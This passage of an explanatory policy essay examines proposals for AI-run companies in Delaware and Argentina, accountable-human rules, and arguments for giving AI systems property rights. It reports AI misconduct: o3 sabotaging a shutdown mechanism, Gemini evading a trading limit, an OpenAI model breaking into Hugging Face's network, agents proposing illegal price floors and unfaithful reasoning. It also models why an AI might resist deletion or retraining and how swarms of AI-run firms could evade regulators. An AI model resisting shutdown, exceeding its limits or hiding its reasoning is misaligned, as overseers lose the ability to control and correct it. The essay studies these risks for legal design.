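On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer about the plan. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports his concern that putting an AI in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harm. Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do on AI. Meyer's office said only that it was reviewing the letter. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the liability shield looked too generous and its justification underdeveloped.

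How much the shield protects the member depends largely on which reading of the capital rules is right. If the member has to keep replenishing the company's capital, it is worse off than the owner of an ordinary LLC, and few businesses would want to apply. If the shield caps the member's loss, the member has roughly the same protection as an LLC owner but must keep some cash in the company.

Comer's concern is more serious when applied to managers. An AIC has no human manager whom a victim could sue or a court could jail for fraud, and the draft does not require anyone at the member to review what the agent does. A member that never reviewed the agent's work would own something close to one of Hoel and Aguirre's M-corps. Making the member liable for fraud that reasonable supervision would have caught could solve much of this problem.

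There is still time to change the draft. On November 19, 2026, Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the subcommittee that worked on it, expects legislators to consider it in 2027. Because the bill creates a tax and fees, it will need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

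## Argentina's bill for non-human corporations

Delaware's draft would give every Artificial Intelligence Company exactly one owner. Argentina's government has proposed something that sounds more radical, a company with no humans in it. On May 29, 2026, President Javier Milei sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law, and it includes two legal forms for businesses run by software.

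Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister who sponsors the bill, promoted the idea before the bill was drafted. At a business fair in Buenos Aires, he predicted that AI agents would make up 90% of the economy within ten years. El Cronista reports that he imagined a country of 50 million Argentines and 500 million AI agents, with the agents producing for the whole world and paying tax in Argentina.

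### The automated company and the DAO

An automated company does its business through algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, describes automation as an option for companies in general, but those that use it must include "Automated" in their names. Any type of company could have a single member, and that member could be another single-member company.

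The second form is a DAO, which the bill calls a Decentralized Autonomous Operational Company. Articles 258 to 265 set out its requirements. Its administrators must be human, and the public register must record their appointment and departure. Its founding document must name a promoter, who signs it and sets up the company. The document must also explain how the software ensures that only people who have passed an identity check can acquire or transfer tokens.

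Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, describes human shareholders as optional under the bill, but points out that the DAO, the bill's most autonomous form, still needs a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. A DAO with identified token holders and registered administrators has more named humans than many ordinary companies.

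It is less clear which humans an automated company needs. In *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create 'non-human companies'* (Pollio, 2026), the Argentine lawyer Pablo Serdán says the bill would give an AI agent its own legal entity "without requiring a human behind it". Marval's summary allows a more cautious reading, in which an automated company is an ordinary company with an extra word in its name and the usual rules about directors and shareholders may still apply. Even then, a company's bylaws might remove some of those rules, because the bill generally lets bylaws prevail over the statute.

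Milei has also written that companies would have to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners, the humans who own or control them in the end. A company without shareholders would have trouble doing that. Under international anti-money-laundering standards, a company with no such owner names whoever controls it by other means or, failing that, its most senior manager. If that manager were an AI agent, the company would have no human to name.

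Marval's point about single-member companies suggests a way to remove the shareholders anyway. Two automated companies could each become the other's only member, as in Bayern's pair of LLCs. Argentina's current law forbids forming companies through shareholdings in each other, so this would work only if the new law dropped that ban.

### Who pays after the company is registered

The promoter's unlimited liability is a weaker protection than it sounds, because it lasts only until the DAO is properly registered. The promoter is jointly liable for obligations taken on while setting up the DAO. Upon registration, the DAO takes over those obligations and the promoter is released from them.

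Suppose Ines sets up a DAO to sell tea and orders $40,000 of packaging for it before it is registered. If the registration fails, she owes the $40,000. If it succeeds, the DAO owes the money instead, even if it has only $5,000. The supplier then can't collect from Ines, though it may have accepted the order because she was personally liable.

After registration, the company's own assets must cover unpaid debts and any harm its software causes. A DAO's administrators are personally liable only if they act with intent, abuse their powers, or break the law, the bylaws or their instructions. This list does not include carelessness, so an administrator paid to sign whatever the software produced would have a fair chance of escaping liability. A court might still decide that an administrator who never checked the software had broken a legal duty to supervise it.

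Serdán sees three problems with the rules for automated companies. A victim whose losses exceed the company's assets bears the difference. No human can be disqualified or prosecuted for what the algorithm did. The victim also needs a court order to see the code, which means going to court before finding out what went wrong.

The first objection is the judgment-proof problem, and the bill seems to do little about it. Marval's summary mentions neither compulsory insurance nor a minimum capital for automated companies. The bill would also let founders contribute digital assets, credits, rights and other intangibles with economic value in place of cash, according to iProfesional's *Habilitarían empresas manejadas por inteligencia artificial y sin empleados* (2026). If a founder put in tokens worth $1 million and they lost 92% of their value, as Fartcoin did, the company would have $80,000 left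 for its victims.

A 2017 law made Argentine companies criminally liable for bribery and some related offences, so Serdán's second objection, that they cannot commit crimes, goes too far. A person who deliberately used an automated company to defraud customers could also be prosecuted like any other fraudster. The difficult case is an agent that commits the fraud on its own initiative. According to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), the most delicate legal question in the bill is how to attribute and prove intent and responsibility when a business has no human operators.

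The DAO rules give somewhat better access to the code than Serdán's description suggests. The authorities could demand information about how a DAO's technology works, and would need a court order only for parts protected as intellectual property or trade secrets. Most companies would probably claim that protection for the parts that matter in a lawsuit.

### Money laundering and tax

The bill has stricter rules on money laundering than on compensation. A DAO that has to register with Argentina's Financial Information Unit, for example because it deals in cryptocurrency, must check the identity of its token holders and make one of its representatives the compliance officer. If somebody changes the software so that it no longer identifies the members properly, the DAO has to dissolve, so it can't lawfully begin with known owners and become anonymous later.

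The tax rules matter most to Sturzenegger's argument, but Marval's summary of the bill lists none. Automated companies would presumably pay the same taxes as other companies. The companies running his 500 million agents would owe the tax, not the agents themselves, and one company might run a single agent or a million.

Such companies would also be easy to move. Unlike a car factory, a company with no premises or staff could respond to a tax rise by registering in a country with lower taxes. LoPucki expected governments to compete for software-controlled companies by offering permissive rules, and they could compete on tax too. Alejandro "Topo" Rodríguez, a former member of Congress, asked whether Argentina would be the only country trying to attract these businesses. He added that the plan could multiply the country's GDP by six without creating any jobs.

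GDP would also be a poor measure of what Argentines gained. Suppose an automated company registered in Buenos Aires and owned by an investor in Miami makes a profit of $10 million. If the company pays tax at 30%, Argentina gets $3 million and the investor can take the other $7 million abroad, but the whole $10 million could count towards Argentina's GDP.

### Who profits when there are no shareholders

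If the same company had no shareholders, the $7 million would have no obvious recipient. In an ordinary automated company the profits go to the shareholders, and in a DAO they would presumably go to the token holders. Marval's summary mentions no rule for a company that has neither. Unless the bylaws named a recipient, the money would stay in the company, as in Bayern's memberless LLC. The agent could then spend it on computing, new businesses or anything else the bylaws allowed.

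Some of the money would probably go to the company's suppliers. For example, if the founder keeps the rights to the agent's software and charges the company $6.5 million a year to use it, the company's profit falls from $10 million to $3.5 million, and its tax falls from $3 million to $1.05 million. The founder owns no shares but receives most of what the business earns, and Argentina may lose much of the tax if the founder lives abroad. Tax authorities can challenge inflated payments between related parties, but a founder with no shares could deny being related to the company. The developer of the underlying AI model could also take a large part of the profit by raising its prices, if switching to another model were difficult.

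This makes "ownerless" misleading. A person who sets the price of the company's largest expense can take its profits as an owner would, without being registered as an owner or having the liability or disclosure duties that might come with ownership.

Shareholders can normally vote to change a company's purpose or close it. Under the bill, a company that doesn't specify a purpose may carry on any lawful activity, so an agent could move from selling tea to trading cryptocurrency without a vote. If the bylaws let only the agent amend them, no human in the company could stop the agent. Creditors could still force an insolvent company into bankruptcy, and a court could act against an illegal one, but a solvent company that obeyed the law might continue for as long as somebody supplied it with computing power.

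Under Article 265, a DAO also dissolves if its main software can never run again, or if it permanently loses access to that software through no fault of its members. A lost key could therefore end the company, but its tokens might be stuck in a wallet that no liquidator could open. If a company without members closed, a liquidator would also need to know who should get any money left after paying creditors. Marval's summary does not cover that either.

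A regulator could ordinarily fill some of these gaps with rules, but the bill bars public registries and enforcement authorities from issuing resolutions that restrict its provisions or add conditions to them. Founders would therefore use their bylaws to fill many of the gaps, and judges would have to deal with the results.

### The government's case

Milei made the case for the bill in the Financial Times. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, he cited the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602 and argued that limited liability had made the Industrial Revolution possible. In his view, AI now needs a similar legal innovation.

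The comparison fits automated companies with investors better than those without, because limited liability cannot encourage investment in a company that has no shareholders. The historical claim is also doubtful, since Britain did not make limited liability generally available until 1855, when its Industrial Revolution was well advanced.

Milei also cited *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, an American case in which a judge let customers sue token holders as general partners. The case is a reasonable argument for letting DAOs register, as Wyoming and the Marshall Islands already do. But those token holders were humans who wanted protection from the DAO's debts, and it gives no reason to remove humans from a company.

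Sturzenegger and two other officials defended the bill in the Senate on June 24. Paula Taddei Farfán, a government legal official, argued that the state should stop presuming it knows better than private individuals how to organize their businesses (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). This is a good argument about relations between partners, who can read the bylaws before they join, but it is much weaker when applied to people the company injures, because they never agreed to the bylaws.

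Sturzenegger told the senators there was "no reason to think" that such companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Andon Labs' shops give some reason to think they would be, because their agents lost track of rules and orders and humans had to correct them. Newer agents may make fewer mistakes than human managers, but a company with a competent manager can still be dangerous if its victims can't collect compensation and nobody in charge fears punishment.

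### Opposition and progress in Congress

The plan's critics abroad include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and The Economist. One of the harshest in Argentina is Ricardo Nissen, who ran the Inspección General de Justicia, the company registry in Buenos Aires, under the previous president. Nissen agrees that the 1972 law needs changing. But he told senators in August that this bill would enshrine companies as a trap and a place for dishonest dealing, according to La Prensa's *Senado* (2026). He fears that rich people will hide behind these companies and escape unharmed.

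Patricia Bullrich, who leads Milei's party in the Senate, replied by attacking Nissen's record. As registrar, he had resisted a simplified type of company that Congress created under an earlier government, because he considered it a tool for money laundering and tax evasion. That dispute probably helps explain why the new bill limits what registries can do. The bill would prevent a hostile registrar from blocking a form that Congress had approved, but it would also restrict one who had found a real abuse.

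The June hearing ended without the committee report that normally precedes a vote. Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado* that the bill then stalled until August 11, when the governing party revived it. La Prensa expected at least two more hearings before a report. The committee heard from specialists again on August 19, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). As of early December 2026, that session appears to be the latest reported step, with no vote in either chamber.

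A separate bill in the lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also allow automated companies with limited liability, but on stricter terms. Each company would need a human living in Argentina who was responsible for the lawful operation of its software and for its obligations to the tax authorities, workers and consumers. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, the administrators, and any members who had tolerated the vacancy, would be personally liable for debts that arose during it. Companies above a certain size or level of risk would have to buy liability insurance, and all of them would have to keep records from which a court could reconstruct important automated decisions. If a DAO operated anonymously, whoever had actually governed it or benefited from its activity would have unlimited liability. A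 founder who collected the profits through a software licence would therefore be liable for the DAO's debts even without owning tokens.

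## The proposal that every company must have an accountable human

SIMOSO would make a human in Argentina answer for each automated company. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) propose a similar rule for every company. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist and writer, and Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In much of the paper, they argue that today's AI systems are not conscious in a way that would entitle them to human rights. They also warn that an AI, conscious or not, could use the rights of a company it runs. They call a company with no human in real control a machine corporation, or M-corp.

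### How software could use a company's rights

A company can own property, make contracts and go to court, and in the United States it can also spend money on elections. Giving an artificial person these powers is tolerable partly because humans run it, and a court can jail those who use it to commit crimes. If software runs the company instead, the company keeps its rights, but the software making its decisions can't be jailed. Software can also copy itself, so when a court shuts down one such company, a copy of the software that managed it can carry on the business in another.

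Hoel (2026) writes in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that an AI running a company "inherits all those rights too". That is true only if nobody can overrule it. Tom, the tea company's human manager, could have spent its money on a political campaign, but only until the investors dismissed him. Hoel and Aguirre write that Delaware's draft would in practice give an AI agent the rights of a corporation, but an AIC's owner could retrain or replace the agent at any time. Their description fits Bayern's pair of LLCs much better, because no human could dismiss the software that controls those companies.

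A human fraudster who runs 50 companies usually needs accomplices, and prosecutors can offer one of them a shorter sentence for testifying against the rest. Prosecutors can't offer that deal to copies of an agent, because the copies don't face a sentence, so copying gives a criminal an advantage. But with a court order, investigators could put a copy of the agent in a simulated business and watch what it did, which would give them evidence that no human suspect would provide.

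### Thousands of companies in the Marshall Islands

In Hoel and Aguirre's main scenario, as Markovic describes it, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already accepts DAOs, and do business in America or Europe. When regulators go after one, the group files court challenges all at once, moves whatever assets a court could reach to sister companies, and creates new companies to hold them. This is a version of what security researchers call a Sybil attack, in which one attacker runs many fake identities, except that here the identities would be real companies, each with the right to sue.

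Suppose each company earns $20,000 a month, costs $5,000 to replace and has $10,000 that a court could seize. If regulators take 18 months to close one, it earns $360,000 and the group loses $15,000. If they can freeze its accounts within two weeks, it earns about $10,000, which is less than the group loses, so starting another one no longer pays. Regulators would therefore gain more from acting quickly than from imposing larger fines, which the company couldn't pay.

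The scenario also needs more humans than it seems to. The Marshall Islands requires at least one person to pass an identity check for each DAO. The same person might do this for thousands of companies, but regulators could then more easily link the companies by that person's name and ask a judge to freeze them all. American courts generally require a company to appear through a licensed lawyer, so thousands of court challenges would take many lawyers. Judges can penalize lawyers who file baseless challenges.

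### Deterrence without prison

The judgment-proof formula covers only money, but a human manager also has to think about prison. To include this, let q be the chance that the manager goes to prison and J the amount the manager would pay to avoid it. A manager who owns the whole business breaks the rule when

G > p × min(L, A) + q × J

The company with $0.5 million in assets stood to gain $1 million by breaking the rule, at an expected cost of only $0.1 million. Suppose its manager also faces a 5% chance of a prison sentence and would pay $20 million to avoid it. That raises the expected cost to $1.1 million, which is more than the gain. If software replaces the manager, the expected cost falls back to $0.1 million.

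The threat of prison deters an employee even more, because the employee risks just as much for a small part of the gain. If Tom would receive a $100,000 bonus from the scheme, a 0.5% chance of the same sentence would be enough to offset it.

In practice q is often tiny. Jesse Eisinger's 2014 article in The New York Times Magazine was titled *Why Only One Top Banker Went to Jail for the Financial Crisis*. In complicated corporate cases like those from the crisis, an M-corp would have only a small advantage over its human competitors. The advantage would be greater in simple frauds, where prosecutors can usually show who did what.

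AI agents also don't always behave like the calculating company in the formula. Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss, and it didn't weigh the likely fine when it refused to supply harmful substances. An agent that cares little about money may be harder to corrupt, but a fine will not deter it.

### Other ways to deter an M-corp

Capital rules would be a good answer to copying. Copying an agent costs almost nothing, but each new company would need its own money. If the minimum were $250,000, a thousand M-corps would need $250 million that courts could reach. Governments would have to enforce the minimum on foreign companies too, or the group would register in a country without one.

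*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) is mainly about AI systems that might one day count as natural persons, but it also argues that AI-run corporations pose no comparable problem, because governments can dissolve the corporations they create. This argument is sound for an AIC, which Delaware could dissolve. It is weaker for a company from the Marshall Islands, which an American state can bar from doing business but cannot dissolve. Dissolving a company also doesn't delete its agent, which could start work at another company the same day.

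Human criminals already do much of what Hoel and Aguirre fear. The Panama Papers, which journalists obtained from a single law firm and began publishing in 2016, covered about 214,000 offshore entities. But most shell companies only hold assets, so their owners need few staff. AI agents could let a small group run a thousand companies that actually trade, each with its own customers and contracts. Andon Labs' shops suggest this is still hard to do profitably, at least in honest retail.

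### Finding intent in a billion documents

Many crimes require proof of intent, which prosecutors usually find in employees' messages and testimony. For an M-corp, that proof would be in its agents' reasoning logs, which could run to millions or billions of documents. A lawyer reading 50 an hour would need about ten working years to get through a million. Investigators could use AI to search them, as lawyers already do with email, so the volume alone may not be a serious obstacle.

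A bigger problem is that an agent's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that humans find hard to read, which researchers call neuralese.

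Hoel and Aguirre would ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and would make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. The ban would preserve useful evidence. For example, Nof1 discovered that Gemini was evading its trading limit only because the model's private reasoning was in plain language. But readable logs can still mislead a court, so the presumption of intent in Delaware's draft seems more useful. Under that presumption, prosecutors or victims would not have to find an incriminating sentence first.

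### Who would take the job

Hoel and Aguirre's main remedy would bar a company from forming or doing business in a jurisdiction unless a human the authorities could identify had real control over it and answered for its conduct. Most businesses already meet this condition. Andon Labs, for example, could readily name one of its founders as the accountable human for Andon Market.

They admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to be the accountable human. People have long taken money to be named as company directors. Sark, a small island in the English Channel, had fewer than 600 residents in the 1990s, and a review for the British government estimated in 1998 that they held about 15,000 company directorships.

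An M-corp could pay little for an accountable human, because it would look for somebody with little to lose. Suppose a person would accept a prison sentence for $500,000 and sees a 1% chance of getting one. That person might take the job for little more than $5,000. The M-corp's expected cost would rise from $100,000 to about $105,000, against a gain of $1 million, so the rule would achieve almost nothing.

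A limit on the number of companies per person would help, because one person responsible for a thousand companies would have less than two and a half minutes a week for each. India, for example, lets one person be a director of no more than 20 companies. Under the same limit, a thousand M-corps would need 50 people, each of whom could also become a witness.

The rule could also punish the wrong person. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) warns that a company may name an employee who approved a system but did not design it and had little power to stop it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The article cites an interview study of 16 workers in health care, finance and management, who had to explain and defend AI systems' decisions.

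A law would have to define "real control" in a way that excludes both the paid stranger and the powerless employee. It could reasonably require that the person can see what the agent is doing, change its instructions and switch it off. If nobody at the company met the definition, the law could hold its owners or founders responsible instead, much as SIMOSO would make administrators personally liable when the human's post stays vacant for too long.

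Lawmakers would also have to decide what the accountable human can be guilty of. If prosecutors had to prove that the person intended the crime, someone who never looked at the agent's work would usually escape conviction. American law is stricter about some offences that endanger the public. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. John Park, who was fined $250, had left the cleaning to others but had the authority to make sure it was done. A similar rule for AI-run companies would give the accountable human a reason to supervise the agent, though a long prison sentence for carelessness would be much harder to justify than a small fine.

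### Licence plates and bank accounts

Hoel and Aguirre also want a national registry that gives each AI agent an identifier, like a car's licence plate, and links it to a human supervisor. Blycha and colleagues propose a more elaborate registry that would attach machine-readable legal rules to each agent, check its actions against them as it works, and let someone revoke its authority. They argue that businesses should deal only with registered agents, which would give even reluctant owners a reason to register theirs. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #87*, describe another proposal, the Accountable Agents Framework, which is meant to make agents accountable for what they do online.

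Blycha and colleagues would link each agent to an identified legal person, which can be a company. An M-corp could therefore register its own agents and leave investigators with only the name of a company that nobody controls. Requiring a human supervisor, as Hoel and Aguirre propose, closes that gap unless the supervisor is another paid stranger.

Licence plates are also easier to enforce than agent identifiers because a car is a single object that the police can stop. An agent's owner could copy its identifier along with its software, or run a downloaded model with no identifier. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 report from Anthropic that AI models may be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre. A registry would therefore catch few determined criminals directly, but it would let a cautious supplier refuse an order from an agent with no accountable human.

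Banks could do more. Hoel and Aguirre suggest that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, could update them so that M-corps can't get bank accounts. Hoel and Aguirre also admit they don't know how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another. Changing the banking standards may be the best available answer, because it would reach companies wherever they had registered. An M-corp could still keep cryptocurrency in a wallet, but its landlord and most of its customers would expect to use ordinary money.

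### What existing laws and bills cover

The state bans on AI personhood probably would not apply to M-corps or Bayern's LLCs, because neither requires the software to become a legal person.

Ohio's House Bill 469, which state representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would go further by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. That would rule out an AI manager like the one in Delaware's draft, at least for companies formed in Ohio. But a founder could appoint a human manager who approves whatever the software produces, or form the company elsewhere. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that the legislature was unlikely to pass any AI regulation by its December deadline. If the bill doesn't pass by then, its supporters would have to reintroduce it in 2027.

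California's Assembly Bill 316 created the Civil Code section that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. An M-corp could not use that excuse in a Californian court, but this would do little to help a victim if the company had no money. The law may be more useful against the model's developer, whom it also covers, though the victim would still have to prove that the developer was at fault or sold a defective product.

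Rossini (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that the most important remaining gaps are in the liability of model developers. A discussion draft in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Developers usually have far more money than an M-corp would, so making them liable could help victims more than naming an accountable human. The draft fits best when an agent exceeds its instructions. If a founder told the agent to defraud people, the developer could argue that the founder intended the fraud. Victims would also find it hard to collect damages from a foreign developer that gives its models away.

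*Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) proposes that Congress make companies that build or deploy automated systems liable for the output, unless a human adopts it as their own. The paper notes that Congress has passed no law specifically on AI agents, and describes how an OpenAI model broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a poorly controlled experiment in July 2026. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about safety.

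Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators in such cases can weaken their own position by calling the agent "rogue". The word draws attention to the model's behaviour and away from the managers who decided how to build and test it. An accountable-human rule would draw attention back to those managers, and OpenAI has many people who could fill the role.

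### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Another approach is to build agents that obey the law even when their owners don't want them to. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn about "AI henchmen", loyal agents willing to break the law for their principals. They propose that the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and that it require developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders. This requirement would matter most in government, where a leader who wanted to abuse power might otherwise replace reluctant officials with obedient agents.

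An M-corp's agent that refuses to commit fraud could prevent harm where fines and prison fail, even if the company has only $500 or nobody is in charge. The refusal would protect victims in advance, while an accountable human can only try to prevent the harm by watching the agent or answer for it afterwards.

Current agents are not reliable enough for this. Claude Opus 5 proposed price floors after noting that they might be illegal, and Luna offered women less than a man despite equal-pay laws. Nobody ordered either agent to break the law, so teaching agents to refuse illegal orders would solve only part of the problem.

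An owner can also get around a law-abiding agent by using a different model, retraining a downloaded one, or dividing a fraud into small tasks that each look innocent. If one agent writes a revenue forecast from false figures it has no reason to doubt, and another emails it to investors, both may miss the fraud. Enforcing a legal requirement to use law-abiding agents would therefore take inspectors who could test whole businesses, and the businesses with the most to hide would try to avoid inspection.

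Laws are also often vague, so an agent has to decide what to do when lawyers disagree. If it refuses everything doubtful, it will turn down plenty of legitimate business, and its owner will want to replace it. If it accepts whatever it can defend, it may become very good at finding loopholes. Kolt points out that legislators did not write today's laws with superintelligent agents in mind, and expects agents to help write and interpret future laws. As LoPucki feared, an M-corp whose agent obeyed every law could still spend its profits on getting inconvenient laws changed.

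## Proposals to let AI systems own property

A fine does little to deter an AI agent that owns nothing. Some lawyers and philosophers therefore propose letting AI systems own property, either directly or through a company, so that they have a financial incentive to obey the law.

### A game between humans and a capable AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that violent conflict between humans and AI would be less likely if AI systems had some of the rights that companies already have. Their argument concerns AI systems that have goals at least partly in conflict with those of humans and that can predict how others will act and plan around them. These systems would also have some chance of escaping human control but no certainty of winning a fight. Salib and Goldstein place today's models below this range of power because humans can switch them off. A much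 stronger AI might have nothing to fear or gain from humans, so the law could do little about it. The AI doesn't have to be conscious. *AI Rights for Human Safety* defines a goal as a result that the system's actions tend to bring about.

Under current law, an AI would be its developer's property. Suppose its goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%. The developer would want to replace it, and the police and the courts would take the developer's side. The AI can't achieve its goals if the developer deletes or retrains it, so it has a reason to resist.

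In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side can either attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control. The AI attacks by doing anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Each side aims to disable the other permanently, because a survivor could strike back. In each cell below, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

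| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans leave the AI alone, it gets 3,000 by leaving them alone and 5,000 by attacking. If humans attack, it gets nothing by leaving them alone and 1,000 by attacking. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Economists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

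The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order follows from the assumptions that an attacker can seize the loser's resources, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that a war between two attackers destroys the most. If a surprise attack left the attacker worse off than peace would, the two sides might avoid war without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. They treat humanity as a single player, which may understate the danger, because the developer gets the benefit of replacing the AI while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

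Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down if they can, and a court can't threaten anything worse.

### Why a ban on deletion may not be enough

Lawmakers could forbid developers to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent, while still letting them put it to work. Salib and Goldstein model this as a transfer of 1,500 from humans to the AI. If humans exploit the AI and it obeys, the AI now gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by attacking. Humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so neither side starts a war.

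This peace is fragile. It requires that the AI get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack in the original game yielded only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could satisfy both sides. The AI also has reason to doubt humans' promise, because humans must give something up whenever they treat it better. If humans expected the AI to become more powerful, they might prefer to break the promise while they could still win.

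### How trade changes the game

In Salib and Goldstein's example of a trade, a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6, so both gain if the buyer pays 3. Without a court, whichever side receives the goods or the money first does best by giving nothing in return. Both can see this in advance, so they don't trade. A court that awards damages makes cheating unprofitable.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore give capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them. They consider political rights, such as voting, unnecessary. They don't think humans and AI systems could rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But the two sides could make billions of ordinary deals, such as trading computing power for a cancer drug, and whichever side attacked would lose all future deals.

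A simplified calculation shows how much trade this would take. Suppose peace is still worth 3,000 to each side, trade adds g every year from now on, and δ is again the discount factor, here for one year. The trade is then worth g ÷ (1 − δ) in total. A surprise attack is worth 5,000 but ends the trade, so peace is better when

3,000 + g ÷ (1 − δ) > 5,000

If δ is 0.95, trade has to be worth more than 100 a year to keep the peace. If the AI became strong enough to gain 8,000 from an attack, trade would have to be worth more than 250 a year.

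Even then, a side that expects an attack does better by fighting than by doing nothing. In this version, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side also has to believe that the other values the trade enough.

Trade would also require humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they may have it for a long time, even if AI becomes better at every job. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, and that inspecting a warehouse would take it one hour and a human five. The AI still gains by paying the human anything under $1,000 for the whole inspection, because it can spend that hour designing drugs. The argument depends on computing being scarce. If the AI could run another copy of itself for $2 an hour, it would have no reason to pay a human more than $2 for the job. People who owned land, power plants or computers could still trade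 with it, but people with only their labour to sell might not be able to.

Developers would probably oppose the plan. A company that had spent billions of dollars on an AI would lose control of the AI's work, because the AI could accept a better offer from somebody else. Salib and Goldstein think their proposal would win political support more easily than rights based on AI welfare, since humans gain from it. But those gains would be spread across the public, while the losses would fall on a few rich companies.

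### Seventeen copies and a defence contractor's network

The game has only one AI player, but real AI agents often work in groups. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that lets Claude improve its slow internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on an OpenAI model and sends out a cluster of cheap open models. They work with Amazon's Alexa and a network-mapping service, and the connection gets faster. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the cheap models no longer exist, and nobody recognizes the AI agent that approved the connection.

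To hold a human responsible, investigators must know whom each agent was working for, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. To deter the agents themselves, the law also needs thick identity, which means knowing which programs act together towards the same goals. Arbel and colleagues give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame for everything, punishing her won't deter Betty unless Betty cares what happens to her sister.

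It is hard to say how far an AI's goals extend to its copies. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in their instructions that the machine held their only copy. At least some models therefore seem to treat the loss of one copy as less serious when others survive.

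### One registered identity for many agents

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. Like other companies, it would be a legal person. The agents would control its money and computing power but own nothing themselves.

When a human sets up an A-corp, an AI manager receives the company's private key. The company legally acts only when an agent signs with that key or with a token issued under it. The manager can give each copy a token with its own limits, so that one may read the network settings and another may spend up to $100. A supplier checks the signature against a public registry, which can also show the limits. The supplier doesn't need to know whether today's agent is the same one as yesterday's. In the defence contractor case, investigators could follow the signatures from the connection to the A-corp and its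 owner. The A-corp could not escape liability by arguing that one of its copies had gone too far, because anything an agent validly signs counts as the company's act.

The key is also supposed to give the group a common set of goals. Suppose one copy of Claude is trying to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the other compare taxi prices but not buy plane tickets. A manager that shares its key carelessly could lose the company's money to agents with different goals. Arbel and colleagues expect companies that make this mistake to run out of money and computing power, leaving the better-organized ones in business.

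Bankruptcy is a slow way to select good managers, because a company may harm many people before it fails. The same model could then manage another A-corp and make the same mistake. Claudius believed a customer's story about a vote that never took place, so a stranger might persuade a similar agent to hand over its key.

Arbel and colleagues think some businesses would insist on dealing only with A-corps, but that the law would eventually have to require agents that act in public to register. Pedestrians have no say in whether an AI-driven car that hits them is registered, and a money launderer may prefer an agent that nobody can trace. Businesses that failed to check an agent's credentials could share liability for the harm it caused.

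### What an A-corp's owners disclose and risk

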